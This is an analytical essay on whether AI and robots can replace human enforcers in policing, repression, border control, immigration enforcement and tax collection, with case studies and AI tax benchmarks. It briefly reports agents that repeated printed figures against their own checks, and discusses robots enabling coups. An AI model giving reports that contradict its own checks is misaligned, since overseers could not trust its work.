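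A machine that restrains somebody has to use enough force to hold the person but too little to injure them, and the right amount changes whenever the person twists, falls or stops breathing properly. Suppose it gets this right in any given second with a probability of 99.9 percent. In a struggle lasting three minutes, or 180 seconds, its chance of never making a mistake is:

0.999^180 ≈ 84 percent

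A weapon needs to succeed only once. If each shot had a 30 percent chance of hitting, the chance of at least one hit in five shots would be:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 percent

A very unreliable weapon would thus do its task about as well as an extremely reliable restraining machine would do its own. The longer a machine has to restrain someone, the more likely it is to fail at some point, whereas a weapon that fails can fire again. Killing indiscriminately is easier still, because the machine doesn't have to identify anyone.

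Frightening people is also fairly easy. A drone with a loudspeaker can order a crowd to leave without having to move anyone physically. Tear gas works similarly, and Israeli forces dropped it from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. But neither method can move a crowd that has nowhere to go or has decided to stay.

A regime that relied on today's machines would therefore be good at watching, warning and killing people, but would have few options between a warning and lethal force. Police officers can take somebody by the arm, carry away a protester who sits down, or hold a suspect overnight and let her go. If a robot's warning fails and no officers are available, the regime has to back down or use a weapon. Backing down teaches people that they can ignore the robots, while killing them creates martyrs and leaves interrogators unable to question organisers about who else was involved.

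### Iran's cameras and the crackdown of January 2026

Iran installed its dress-code cameras after the protests that began in 2022. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) describes how women also received text messages accusing them of breaking the hijab laws, and others had their vehicles impounded. Officials said they had given more than 97,500 public warnings during the Iranian New Year holiday in 2025. Between June and October that year, the authorities closed at least 50 cafes, restaurants and other establishments for serving women without the hijab. UN investigators had already condemned Iran's use of apps for repression, according to Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025).

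The women who kept defying the rule weren't hiding, so better detection would not have solved the problem. The government could impound a car, but a woman on foot could ignore a warning unless somebody confronted her. In October 2025 an official in Tehran announced squads of "volunteer" hijab enforcers with 80,000 trained members. The number may be exaggerated, but the announcement suggests that the authorities did not expect cameras and text messages to be enough.

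Protests over the economy broke out in Iran on 28 December 2025. They spread nationwide, and protesters began to demand a change in how the country was governed. On the evening of 8 January, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines, and the killing increased sharply soon afterwards. The next day, the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to end the protests "without any restraint".

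The UN Human Rights Council's investigators received reports that police special forces, Revolutionary Guards, plainclothes agents and members of the Basij, a state militia, went to protest sites in Iran. Witnesses saw them fire rifles, heavy machine guns and shotguns into crowds. Videos show men on motorcycles chasing protesters and, in one case, trucks with mounted machine guns driving through residential streets while armed men ordered people indoors. *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran in 2025* (Sato, 2026), by the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, adds accounts of gunmen shooting from rooftops at unarmed crowds. The commander of the police special forces denied that the police had fired on protesters. The weapons in these accounts all need a person to use them.

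Nobody knows how many people died. The table sets out the main figures.

| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian government, January 2026 | 3,117 |
| HRANA, a human rights news agency, by 15 February | 7,015 confirmed and 11,744 under review |
| Families, health workers and organisations that wrote to Sato | Up to tens of thousands |
| Anastasopoulos and Lian | Possibly more than 30,000 |

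The government says that "terrorists" killed 2,427 of the 3,117 people it counts as dead, and that the other 690 were terrorists themselves. Sato calls HRANA's count conservative. If HRANA confirmed every case under review, its total would be 18,759, so the 30,000 that Anastasopoulos and Lian mention is possible but well above what anyone has documented. The blackout and Iran's refusal to admit investigators make it hard to narrow the range. By September, the UN mission had concluded that killings took place "on a massive scale in all provinces" and that many of the violations were crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission counted at least 221 children among the dead.

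HRANA's confirmed dead also include 214 members of the security forces. Machines could have spared the government those losses, and they would not have hesitated to shoot. They would have been less useful for the arrests that followed. A human rights organisation that the UN mission considers credible estimates that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February.

Holding people after such arrests takes far more staff than catching them, as a rough calculation with invented staffing figures illustrates. If each arrest took three officers four hours, 50,000 arrests over 50 days would take 1,500 officers working eight-hour days. If the prisons then held all 50,000 people at once, with one guard on duty for every 20 prisoners, they would need 2,500 guards at any moment. Covering each post around the clock takes about 4.2 people, so the prisons would have to employ 10,500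 guards. Holding people is also easier to automate than catching them, because walls and locks provide most of the restraint. If cameras that recognise fights and medical emergencies let the prisons halve their guards, they would need 5,250 fewer, more than three times the number of officers making arrests, though the remaining guards would still have to enter the cells.

### Penalties that need no force

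A government can often punish people without touching them, because people depend on accounts and permissions that officials or companies can switch off. In June 2025 Iran deactivated the SIM cards of journalists and human rights defenders, apparently because they had criticised the government online. The UN Human Rights Council's investigators found that this cut the users off from banking, education and other essential services, without a court order or a formal charge. To get their numbers back, they had to delete posts, publish support for the government or close their profiles.

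This form of coercion needs no cell or guard, it continues until the person gives in, and software could apply it to thousands of people at once. Chinese courts bar people who refuse to pay court-ordered debts from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets, and officials in Henan reportedly used health codes in the same way. Democracies have these powers too. In February 2022, Canadian banks froze more than 200 accounts under emergency powers during the truckers' protests in Ottawa.

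Police still had to clear the trucks and protesters from the streets of Ottawa. Blocking an account puts pressure on a person, but it can't physically remove anyone who has decided to stay. It also works badly on people who use cash, borrow a friend's phone or have already lost their jobs. Banks and telephone companies have to cooperate, so the government depends on their staff, or on the software that replaces those staff.

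Remote penalties also do wide damage when a government applies them to everyone. Iran's January shutdown lasted about three weeks before a partial restoration, and Sato reports that small and medium-sized businesses that sold online lost as much as 80 to 90 percent of their revenue. The shutdown also disrupted financial transactions and access to emergency services. A government that cuts the networks can no longer send warnings or penalties over them, and may lose contact with remote-controlled machines unless these have a separate link. Sato describes a move towards a more selective system, in which some institutions grant access to international services only to people who register or pass a security check. That would let the government disconnect its critics while keeping businesses online.

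### Fewer enforcers, or none

Barak argues on the blog Windows on Theory that AI could help destroy democracy without any progress in what he calls the "world of atoms". The government already has a monopoly on violence, so it has people who can make arrests. It has lacked a large, obedient bureaucracy to tell them whom to arrest. Barak thinks AI could fill that role without being as intelligent as a Nobel laureate, and gives the example of an automated tax agency that investigates its leaders' political enemies on a large scale.

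Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought, by contrast, are most worried about robots and drones that completely replace soldiers. Their view is compatible with Barak's, because he asks how a ruler could repress people with far fewer willing helpers, and they ask how a ruler could do it with none.

Suppose a security agency has 800 people at desks and 200 who make arrests. If AI did nine-tenths of the desk work, the agency would need 280 people instead of 1,000. That supports Barak's claim, and the 200 might not know that a case was political, since they would see only a name, an address and a warrant. But if those 200 refused, nobody would be arrested. To rule that out, the agency would need machines that can do their work, as Forethought assumes.

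Barak's argument applies much better to punishing selected individuals than to suppressing a mass uprising. A few hundred officers can arrest a country's leading dissidents one at a time. In January 2026 Iran's government faced millions of people across every province at once, and needed large numbers of armed men prepared to shoot.

Seizing power can take far fewer people than policing a city. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army does not intervene. The attackers mainly have to occupy a few buildings and frighten or kill anyone who resists. These are the parts of physical coercion that machines do best, so robots may be able to carry out a coup before they can police a city.

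People disagree about whether they could then keep control. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and that a state's military strength may no longer depend on its popularity. One reader objected that the hard part of any occupation is getting people to accept the government, and that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the state was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. A defender of the essay replied that a state living off mines and robots would need its people's acceptance less.

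The objection is right that killing people does not make the survivors cooperate, but it overstates how much killing a regime needs to do. Iran has about 90 million people. Even if 30,000 died in January, that was one person in 3,000, and the government outlasted the protests. But it relied on people who also made more than 50,000 arrests, which a force of today's robots could not have done.

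## Border control

Border control is easier to automate than most police work because travellers come to the state and need its permission to enter. They therefore queue, hold still for a camera and hand over their documents. Officers seldom need force to turn somebody away. The work becomes much harder when the state has to decide whether a traveller's story is true, or find somebody who is already in the country.

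### Screening before the journey

The first checks take place before the traveller leaves home. Software can easily compare a passport number with a list of stolen documents. A visa decision usually also requires a prediction, such as whether a student will leave when her course ends.

Since 2018, Canada has used a model trained on past decisions to pick out simple visitor visa applications. The model approves their eligibility automatically, but officers still check for security risks and make every refusal. Britain's Home Office used a tool that rated applicants green, amber or red, partly by nationality, and dropped it in 2020 after campaigners went to court. They argued that closer scrutiny of some nationalities led to more refusals, which then counted against later applicants from the same countries. Canada's model saves labour and cannot refuse anyone, but it can still leave some groups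 waiting longer.

Singapore assesses travellers before they arrive, using machine learning and data from several government systems. Shanmugam (2026), the home affairs minister, said in *ICA Workplan Seminar 2026* that since January the authorities had also ordered airlines not to let certain people board. An airline employee abroad then refuses the traveller, so no border officer has to interview him or send him back. The EU plans to require visitors who don't need a visa to get authorisation online, and according to VisasNews' *Schengen* (2026), this was expected to start in late 2026.

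### Automated gates

An ordinary passport gate compares the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport's chip. It makes only one comparison, so it avoids the long lists that cause false alerts in street surveillance. A lane that doesn't require a passport has to find the traveller in a database instead. Singapore's airports use the iris as well as the face for this, which makes the system much less likely to confuse two people.

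Singapore's Immigration & Checkpoints Authority cleared almost 245 million travellers in 2025. About 127 million of them, or 52 percent, did not show a passport, according to ICA (2026). Most traffic was at the land crossings, where travellers can scan a QR code instead. Arriving foreigners can also use automated lanes without enrolling first. Shanmugam says the average clearance time has fallen from 25 seconds to 10, and that the authority has reduced its headcount while traffic has grown. He doesn't say how much the headcount has fallen.

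Singapore automated its border partly because its population is ageing and its labour force is shrinking, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Annex A*. It has moved many officers to other work instead of dismissing them. Human Resources Online's *Singapore to use biometric clearance for travellers from Changi Airport* reports that 4,000 officers had trained for jobs in assessment and investigation.

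From early 2027, people will be able to clear immigration in Singapore without leaving their cars, while one officer watches several lanes remotely, according to the Immigration & Checkpoints Authority's (ICA) *Advancing the Next Chapter of the New Clearance Concept (NCC)* (2026). ICA found that 94 percent of car travellers needed no help from an officer in a single-lane trial in 2022. If each of the others took two minutes of an officer's time, officers would spend an average of about seven seconds per traveller.

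These systems can recognise people only if the state already has a record of them. The Star's *Higher percentage of travellers refused entry into Singapore with automated lanes* (2024) describes a visitor named Hamza, whose biometrics the authorities did not have because he had never been to Singapore. Shanmugam said they would catch him if he returned, whatever passport he used.

In the United States, border officers at airports compare arriving passengers' faces with passport and visa photographs, and airlines photograph some departing passengers for the same purpose. A 2020 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the departure system met its accuracy goals, including one to identify 90 percent of travellers correctly. The system missed its goal of photographing 97 percent of travellers because airlines did not consistently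 photograph everyone.

### Europe's Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) has so far added work at many borders. It replaces passport stamps with a digital record of visitors from outside the EU, including their faces and fingerprints. Twenty-nine European countries phased it in from October 2025, and it has been fully operational since 10 April 2026.

On that day, the European Commission said that registering a traveller took 70 seconds on average. Airlines and airports reported waits of two to three hours, and a flight to Britain left without 51 of its passengers, according to A4E's *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026). Countries could relax some of the checks over the summer, but this flexibility ended in September. Corry then reported in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (2026) that queues were 150 minutes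 in Prague and 41 minutes in Paris, and that processing each passenger took 90 seconds, up from 20.

An increase of 70 seconds can cause very long queues. The number of officers an airport needs is:

officers = passengers per hour × seconds per passenger / 3,600

If 600 passengers arrive every hour, the airport needs four officers if each passenger takes 20 seconds to process, but 15 if each takes 90 seconds. With ten officers and 90 seconds per passenger, the queue would grow by 200 people an hour. After three hours, a passenger joining it would wait 90 minutes.

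Kiosks and automated gates could do much of this work. A4E, the airlines' association, complains that kiosks are faulty, the gates get limited use and border staff are persistently in short supply. Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner responsible for the system, says it works well and blames delays at airports on too few staff and poor infrastructure (The Connexion's *EES*). Both have an interest, since airlines want shorter queues and the Commission is defending its own system, but they agree there are too few officers.

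The Commission also says that only about 20 of some 1,500 crossing points are having difficulties, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*. If those 20 include busy airports, the share of passengers affected could be much larger.

The extra work should decrease as more visitors return, because officers can check their faces against an existing record. Singapore already has this advantage, since three-quarters of its traffic crosses by land and many of those people probably cross often. It also has one authority running every checkpoint. In October, European airlines and airports proposed letting more visitors enrol before they travel (Liang, 2026, *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*). In December, the industry was still calling the waits unacceptable (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,'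 travel sector says*).

### Tracking overstays

Most visitors to the EES countries may stay no more than 90 days in any 180-day period. Border guards used to count these days from passport stamps, which was slow and easy to get wrong. A computer can do it instantly if it has a record of every entry and exit.

A missing exit record makes somebody who left on time look like an overstayer. If the system failed to record 1 percent of exits after 50 million visits, it would wrongly list 500,000 people as overstayers. The Commission cites this risk as a reason not to suspend the system when queues grow. During the gradual introduction, EU rules required countries to disregard the automatic calculation because the records were incomplete, according to eu-LISA's *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026). Even a perfect record doesn't show where an overstayer is.

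### Why officers refuse people entry

EU-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, recorded 19,985 refusals in the first three months of 2026, which shows how much of the work is judgement.

| Ground for refusal | Refusals | Share | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or conditions of stay not justified | 7,202 | 36% | Judge the traveller's explanation |
| Already stayed three months in six | 4,353 | 22% | Count days |
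| Alert in a European or national database | 3,047 | 15% | Look up a record |
| No valid visa or residence permit | 2,657 | 13% | Look up a record |
| Not enough money for the stay | 1,401 | 7% | Judge what the traveller can afford |
| No valid travel document | 635 | 3% | Check a document |
| Considered a public threat | 473 | 2% | Judge a risk |
| False document, visa or permit | 200 | 1% | Detect a forgery |
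| Refused to give biometrics | 17 | 0.1% | Note the refusal |

About 45 percent of refusals depended mainly on judgement, and better face matching would not have settled them. Only 1 percent were for forgery. In Singapore, officers refused entry to 45,700 foreign visitors in 2025, but detected just 223 people with multiple identities and 37 forged or altered travel documents. These numbers understate the effect of automated gates, which probably deter many impostors.

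Refusals of entry in Singapore rose by 38 percent in 2025. The Immigration & Checkpoints Authority attributes the rise to better targeting and questioning, but it could also include more mistakes. Officers turn people away because they might overstay, work illegally or commit a crime, and someone who is turned away can't show that they wouldn't have done so.

Officers can also notice things that a database does not contain. In June 2025, a driver told an officer at Singapore's Woodlands Checkpoint that he was bringing cat food to a friend. She knew that Singapore restricts pet food imports, so she looked further and found packages containing more than 3 kilograms of heroin. A language model could be used to question the driver and apply the same rule, but somebody would still have to search the boot.

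### Judging a story of persecution

An officer or machine checks an identity by comparing a person with a record. The answer is either right or wrong, and researchers can measure a system's accuracy by testing it on people whose identities they know.

An asylum claim concerns events in another country, often with no documents or witnesses available. An applicant who contradicts herself may be lying, but she may also be traumatised, or an interpreter may have made a mistake. The official also has to predict what would happen if she went home. As when police predict threats, the government may never learn whether the prediction was right, and a model trained on past decisions would copy officials' mistakes.

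AI can help officials with the reading that asylum decisions require. In 2024 Britain's Home Office tested one tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches the department's information on conditions in other countries. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The results came from a few hundred cases, and the officials recorded the data themselves.

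Specialists read every summary before the officials saw it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions, but this can't show whether officials would have noticed the faulty summaries, because they never saw them. The 23-minute saving leaves out the specialists' time. Transcripts can exceed 50 pages, so checking every summary against the original could use up most of the saving. Checking would be much quicker if the summaries showed where in the transcript each fact came from, but they did not.

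Of the 26 users who answered a survey, about six (23 percent) were not fully confident in the information in the summaries that passed this review. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the errors mainly affected certain nationalities, languages or complex cases. Applicants can't easily correct such errors because they don't see the summaries and, according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, are not told that officials use AI.

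The Home Office's AI tool for asylum cases used a model based on GPT-4 (Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*). Today's models are far better at reading long documents, so a new test would probably find fewer faulty summaries. In spring 2026 the government said it had not yet put the tool into operation (Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*). The minister Norris told Parliament that officials can't use it to decide a claim (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). The tool could therefore reduce the number of officials needed per case, but not replace them all.

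### Immigration enforcement inside the United States

Removing people who are already in the country takes much more labour than refusing them at the border. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has bought software to help find and identify them. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* lists a contract with the face recognition company Clearview AI and a $30 million award to the software company Palantir in April 2025. Palantir's platform, ImmigrationOS, is meant to link records, help the agency choose whom to arrest and follow cases through to deportation.

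ICE agents also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to check faces and fingerprints in the street. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used these to identify protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

Searching so many images is much harder than checking a passport at a gate. A search of 1.2 billion images would return about 12 false matches at the error rate the National Physical Laboratory expects for street cameras with a list of 18,000. Mobile Fortify may do far better, since agents can take close-up pictures, set a stricter threshold and check fingerprints. But EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from groups opposed to the app, warns that agents can apparently treat a match as proof of a person's immigration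 status despite contrary evidence. If so, a wrong match could lead directly to detention.

ICE more than doubled in size while adopting these tools. In January 2026 the government announced that the agency had grown from about 10,000 officers and agents to more than 22,000 in less than a year (*ICE Hiring Surge Triggers Capitol Hill Concerns Over Training Standards* (2026)). The increase apparently includes legal staff, according to IBTimes UK's *12,000 New ICE Agents in Line for Deployment*. Acting director Lyons (2026) told Congress in April that the agency had hired 11,000 officers and agents and over 1,800 attorneys.

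The hiring shows that ICE did not expect its software to do the whole job, but not that the software saved no labour. The agency was also trying to do far more than before, with a goal of one million removals a year. The staff it needs is roughly:

staff = removals per year × staff hours per removal / hours one person works per year

If removals quadrupled and software halved the officer hours each one took, the agency would still need twice as many officers. Software that finds people faster can even make extra officers more useful, because it gives them more addresses to visit.

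Money and politics may explain the hiring better than technology. ICE's staffing had stayed flat for years, even when President Trump made the agency a priority in his first term, according to Government Executive (2026). Then Congress gave it $75 billion. The White House set a recruitment target, and Trump's adviser Stephen Miller demanded daily updates on it (Briefly's *The Truth About ICE's Recruiting Push*). With that much money and pressure, ICE would probably have hired thousands of people whatever its software could do. It also hired most of them within months, before it could have learned how much work the new tools would save.

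Researchers would need to know the staff hours per removal before and after ICE adopted the tools, separated into desk work and field work, to tell these explanations apart. Legal work probably still needed people, given the number of new attorneys. Support jobs were harder to fill, but Michigan Public (2026) links this to government shutdowns that left staff without pay, so a shortage of clerks would not show that AI had replaced them.

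Recruitment can also give a government more willing enforcers, which is one of Forethought's fears about AI. The US government said it was looking for "qualified patriotic Americans", according to DW's *How are ICE agents recruited, and who are they?* (2026), and it received about 18 applications for every post, so it could choose people who supported its policy. It is less clear how carefully it chose, since members of Congress questioned whether ICE had lowered its training standards to hire so quickly.

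## Tax collection

While ICE was doubling in size, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was shrinking. It went from about 103,000 employees to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to NYSSCPA's *TIGTA Flags Major IRS Management and Performance Challenges for 2026*. (TIGTA is the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS.) Yet taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion that fiscal year. Enforcement, such as audits and the pursuit of unpaid debts, brought in $93.8 billion, less than 2 percent of the total, according to figures in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Officials didn't have to pursue the rest, mainly because of laws and databases much older than today's AI.

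### How governments automated tax before AI

Under withholding, an employer deducts income tax from each wage payment and sends it to the government. The worker never receives the money, so nobody needs to collect it from her, and the tax agency can deal with one company instead of 5,000 employees.

Governments also rely on third-party reporting, in which someone other than the taxpayer tells the tax agency what she earned. Employers report wages, banks report interest and brokers report share sales. A computer matches these reports to her tax return by her identity number and lists any differences. An agency that has the reports can also fill in the return itself and ask her only to correct it, as in Denmark, where many people with ordinary jobs don't have to do anything.

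Electronic invoicing extends this kind of matching to value added tax (VAT). Suppose a carpenter buys wood for €1,000 plus €200 VAT and sells a table to a shop for €3,000 plus €600 VAT. She owes the tax she charged minus the tax she paid, or €400. If businesses send every invoice to the tax agency in a standard format, a computer can check whether the timber merchant declared the same €200 that the carpenter is claiming back. Italy has required most businesses to send their invoices this way since 2019.

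None of this takes much intelligence, because the program only has to detect that two numbers differ. The hard part is institutional, because the state needs reliable identity numbers, employers who keep books, and a law that makes them report.

### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much tax people evade when somebody else reports their income and when nobody does. They used a representative sample of over 40,000 Danes who filed income tax returns. Inspectors thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. They chose at random because ordinary audits target people who look suspicious, so they can't show how much everyone else evades. The next year, the tax agency sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

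In Denmark, auditors found that about 0.3 percent of the income reported by third parties was missing from tax returns, compared with roughly 40 percent of the income that no third party reported. The second figure is probably too low, since even a thorough audit won't find all hidden cash. Overall evasion was still modest, because third parties reported most income. Audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income the following year, but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any evasion to stop.

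In a simple model of tax evasion, somebody hides income on which she owes tax T. The tax agency catches her with probability p, and she then has to pay the tax plus a fine of f × T.

expected gain = (1 − p) × T − p × f × T

Evading a tax has a positive expected gain whenever p, the chance of getting caught, is below 1 / (1 + f), where f is the fine as a share of the tax evaded. If the fine is half the tax, cheating pays unless p is above 67 percent. No agency audits close to that share of its taxpayers, but a computer that matches every wage report against tax returns brings p close to 1. Kleven and colleagues extended the standard model of evasion by letting the risk of getting caught depend on who reports the income.

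The experiment randomised audits and letters, but not whose income third parties reported, so part of the gap may exist because self-employed people are less honest than employees. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it. The IRS estimates a similar gap for the United States, where people misreport about 1 percent of wages and 55 percent of income that nobody else reports or withholds tax from.

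In tax enforcement, an AI's access to information can matter more than its intelligence. If a plumber leaves ten cash jobs out of his accounts and the remaining figures add up, even a highly capable model will find nothing wrong by reading his return, whereas a simple program would catch him if his customers had reported the payments.

### Where nobody keeps a record

Customers seldom report their purchases. A shop that buys a table wants an invoice so that it can reclaim the VAT, but a family can't reclaim it and may prefer a discount for cash. São Paulo in Brazil has offered shoppers rebates and lottery tickets for requesting receipts, which makes the shoppers third-party reporters.

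The problem is much larger in poor countries, where most people work informally, for themselves or for small employers who keep no books. The International Growth Centre's *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026) notes that tax authorities in developing countries have great difficulty getting information and limited means of enforcement. Better AI would help them less than it would help Denmark, because they have fewer records for it to analyse.

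AI can sometimes create a record of what taxpayers have not declared. In 2022 French officials said software had found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. Pools are easy to photograph because they stay in place and look the same every day, but photographs can't reveal wages paid in cash.

### Choosing whom to audit

Tax agencies already use AI widely. Around 2015, it mattered so little to them that the first international survey of their work didn't ask about it, according to the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025). By 2023, 69 percent of them used it, according to VATupdate (2025), which cites the same survey, covering 58 jurisdictions. They use it mainly to detect evasion and fraud (Olivo, 2026, *Tax Agencies Using AI Mainly To Flag Fraud, OECD Says*). *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026) also lists risk assessment, virtual assistants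 and help with officials' decisions.

These figures count agencies that use AI at all, so they are weak evidence of how much labour it saves. An OECD official gave a more useful figure in June 2026, when she said that some authorities had cut the time they spend tracking VAT non-compliance from nine months to three (Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026)). However, this figure rests only on her account of what agencies told her.

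Predicting who has underpaid tax is easier than predicting who will oppose the government, because any underpayment has already happened and an audit usually shows whether the prediction was right. The agency can therefore use audit results to correct its model. But those results cover only the kinds of people it chooses to audit, so it also needs some random audits like the Danish ones.

Cheaper audits would also change who gets audited. For an agency that cares only about revenue, an audit is worthwhile if:

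precision × average tax recovered > cost of the audit

Suppose an audit costs $5,000 in staff time and recovers $20,000 when it finds evasion. The agency gains as long as more than 25 percent of the people it audits owe money. If AI cut the cost to $500, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent, and the agency could audit 39 honest people for every evader it caught and still break even. Those 39 people would still have to find their receipts and perhaps pay an accountant.

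### Could AI staff a tax agency?

On Windows on Theory, Barak imagined an IRS with an AI workforce. In March 2026 he thought that current models were arguably able, or nearly able, to automate much of its work. Results since then support him much more on some tasks than on others.

**Calculating tax.** *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the facts for 51 fairly simple American tax returns. In July 2025 the best model got 32 percent of the returns completely right, while ordinary tax software gets all of them right. Some errors were tiny. For a taxpayer with a taxable income of $26,000, one model used the tax rates and got $2,789, but the IRS requires people to use a table, which gives $2,792.

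By October 2026, GPT-6 could correctly complete 38 percent of such returns without help and 66 percent with a web search, according to Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*. Without help it filled in 83 percent of the boxes correctly, but one wrong box makes the whole return wrong. The models did far better when they wrote tax software instead of calculating the tax themselves. A model translated the official forms into a program, ran it on returns with known answers and rewrote the parts that gave wrong results. The researchers then tested the finished program on returns that the model hadn't seen.

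| Model | Calculates the return itself, no web search | Writes a program in one attempt | Writes, tests and repairs a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6% | 62.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B (small, open-weight) | – | 0% | 0% |

Once the program works, the agency doesn't need the model again until the law changes. The program also gives two people with identical facts the same answer, which AI agents often fail to do. The method could save a lot of money. Han and colleagues note that the IRS spent $16 million and more than two years building Direct File, its own filing system. But the method needs returns that people have already solved, and a program that gets a few dozen returns right could still make mistakes when it handles millions.

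**Getting the facts.** Taxpayers leave things out. DAPLab's *TaxLab* gives an AI agent an incomplete file and a simulated taxpayer who answers only the exact question asked, so the agent has to realise that something is missing. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 64 percent of the cases perfectly, and Fable 5.1 reached the right final result in 82 percent.

Scores like these can be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax problem whose answer key gave a refund of $10,771 until an audit corrected it to $8,528. One model had reached the original figure by a different calculation. On another problem, a model matched the corrected answer despite an addition error. A tax agency that tests AI therefore has to check the calculations as well as the final number.

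**Examining accounts.** Taxgirl (2026) points out that auditing large companies and partnerships takes much more work than matching one person's documents. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested a small part of this work by asking agents to find one figure in an archive of scanned US Treasury records. The best agent succeeded in 65 percent of attempts. Wrong answers were often one digit off, and agents tended to report the printed figure even when their own check contradicted it. This is a serious fault in an auditor, whose job is largely to notice printed figures that can't be right.

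In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 earned 78 percent of the credit on research questions about corporate tax, but only 49 percent of its answers were right in every respect. Each question took about half an hour and cost about $13, far less than a tax lawyer would charge, so an examiner could still use the model for a first draft. The company under audit can use the same model to defend its accounts, so it matters how capable the tax agency's AI is compared with the company's, which isn't the case for payroll matching.

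**Answering taxpayers.** The best model scored 80 percent on the tax questions in Vals AI's *TaxEval v2* (2026) in September 2026. An agency could raise its success rate by letting software answer only common questions, but it would have to measure the results. In June 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) told the IRS to develop a way to measure the accuracy of the chat tools it already uses for debt collection (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*).

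**Disputes.** Audits, penalties and appeals were among the hardest categories in Vals AI's corporate test. GLM 5.3 had the top score on the test, 71 percent, and cost about $1.80 per question across the whole test. *SteuerLLM* (2026) found that specialised training mattered more than model size alone on German tax law exams. Neither result shows whether AI can judge a taxpayer's credibility, for example when the taxpayer says that the receipts burned in a fire.

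**Seizure.** Most seizure is also done through records. An agency can order a bank to hand over a balance or an employer to deduct a debt from wages, and software can send the order. People are still needed to seize property that no institution holds. The IRS reports that its criminal investigators seized more than $800 million in assets in fiscal 2025. The 1,826 cases of threats and assaults in TIGTA's *Snapshot* suggest that face-to-face work can also be dangerous, though most may have been only threats.

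Barak's claim is therefore reasonable if "much" of the work means routine returns, letters and simple enquiries, a large share of which conventional software had already taken over. The evidence is much weaker for complex audits and contested cases, where a model that is right half or two-thirds of the time needs an experienced examiner to check it.

### When the target is political

Barak argues that leaders could turn a workforce of AI tax agents against their political enemies even if every agent were well behaved, because an agent handling one audit might have no way of knowing why that taxpayer was chosen. A human official can go home, read the news and work out the context, but a model, as Barak describes it, exists only for the length of its task.

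Suppose a matching program finds 100,000 returns with real discrepancies, 1,000 of them from donors to the opposition, and the agency can audit 5,000. A random selection would include about 50 donors. If the leader orders audits of all 1,000 and fills the other places at random, donors make up 20 percent of the audits instead of 1 percent. Each agent sees a real discrepancy and a lawful reason to investigate. Only somebody who has the whole list of audits and knows who the donors are can see the bias.

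Human examiners also work on one file at a time and could miss the pattern, although they can compare notes with colleagues. In 1972 the White House gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters of the president's election opponent and asked for investigations. He locked it in his safe and did nothing. Walters could tell the request was political because he saw the entire list and knew who had sent it.

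An agency could give its AI agents the news, a memory and the full list of audits, but the people who might abuse the system would decide whether the agents got them. Outside supervision is more promising. Barak thinks that AI can make both surveillance and oversight cheaper. A court or parliamentary auditor with the agency's data could compare audit rates between groups every night.

### Whether AI made up for the IRS's lost staff

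The IRS staff cuts are a rough check on how much of a tax agency's work machines can already do. The agency hired thousands of auditors and collectors in 2024, then lost even more in 2025. The table combines staff numbers from Journal of Accountancy with audit revenue from CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*. The 2023 revenue is calculated from the 41 percent rise that TIGTA reported for 2024.

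| Fiscal year | Audit and collection staff at year end | Audit revenue | Audit revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,098 | about $7.1 billion | about $353,000 |
| 2024 | 27,217 | $10.0 billion | about $367,000 |
| 2025 | 19,612 | $6.5 billion | about $331,000 |

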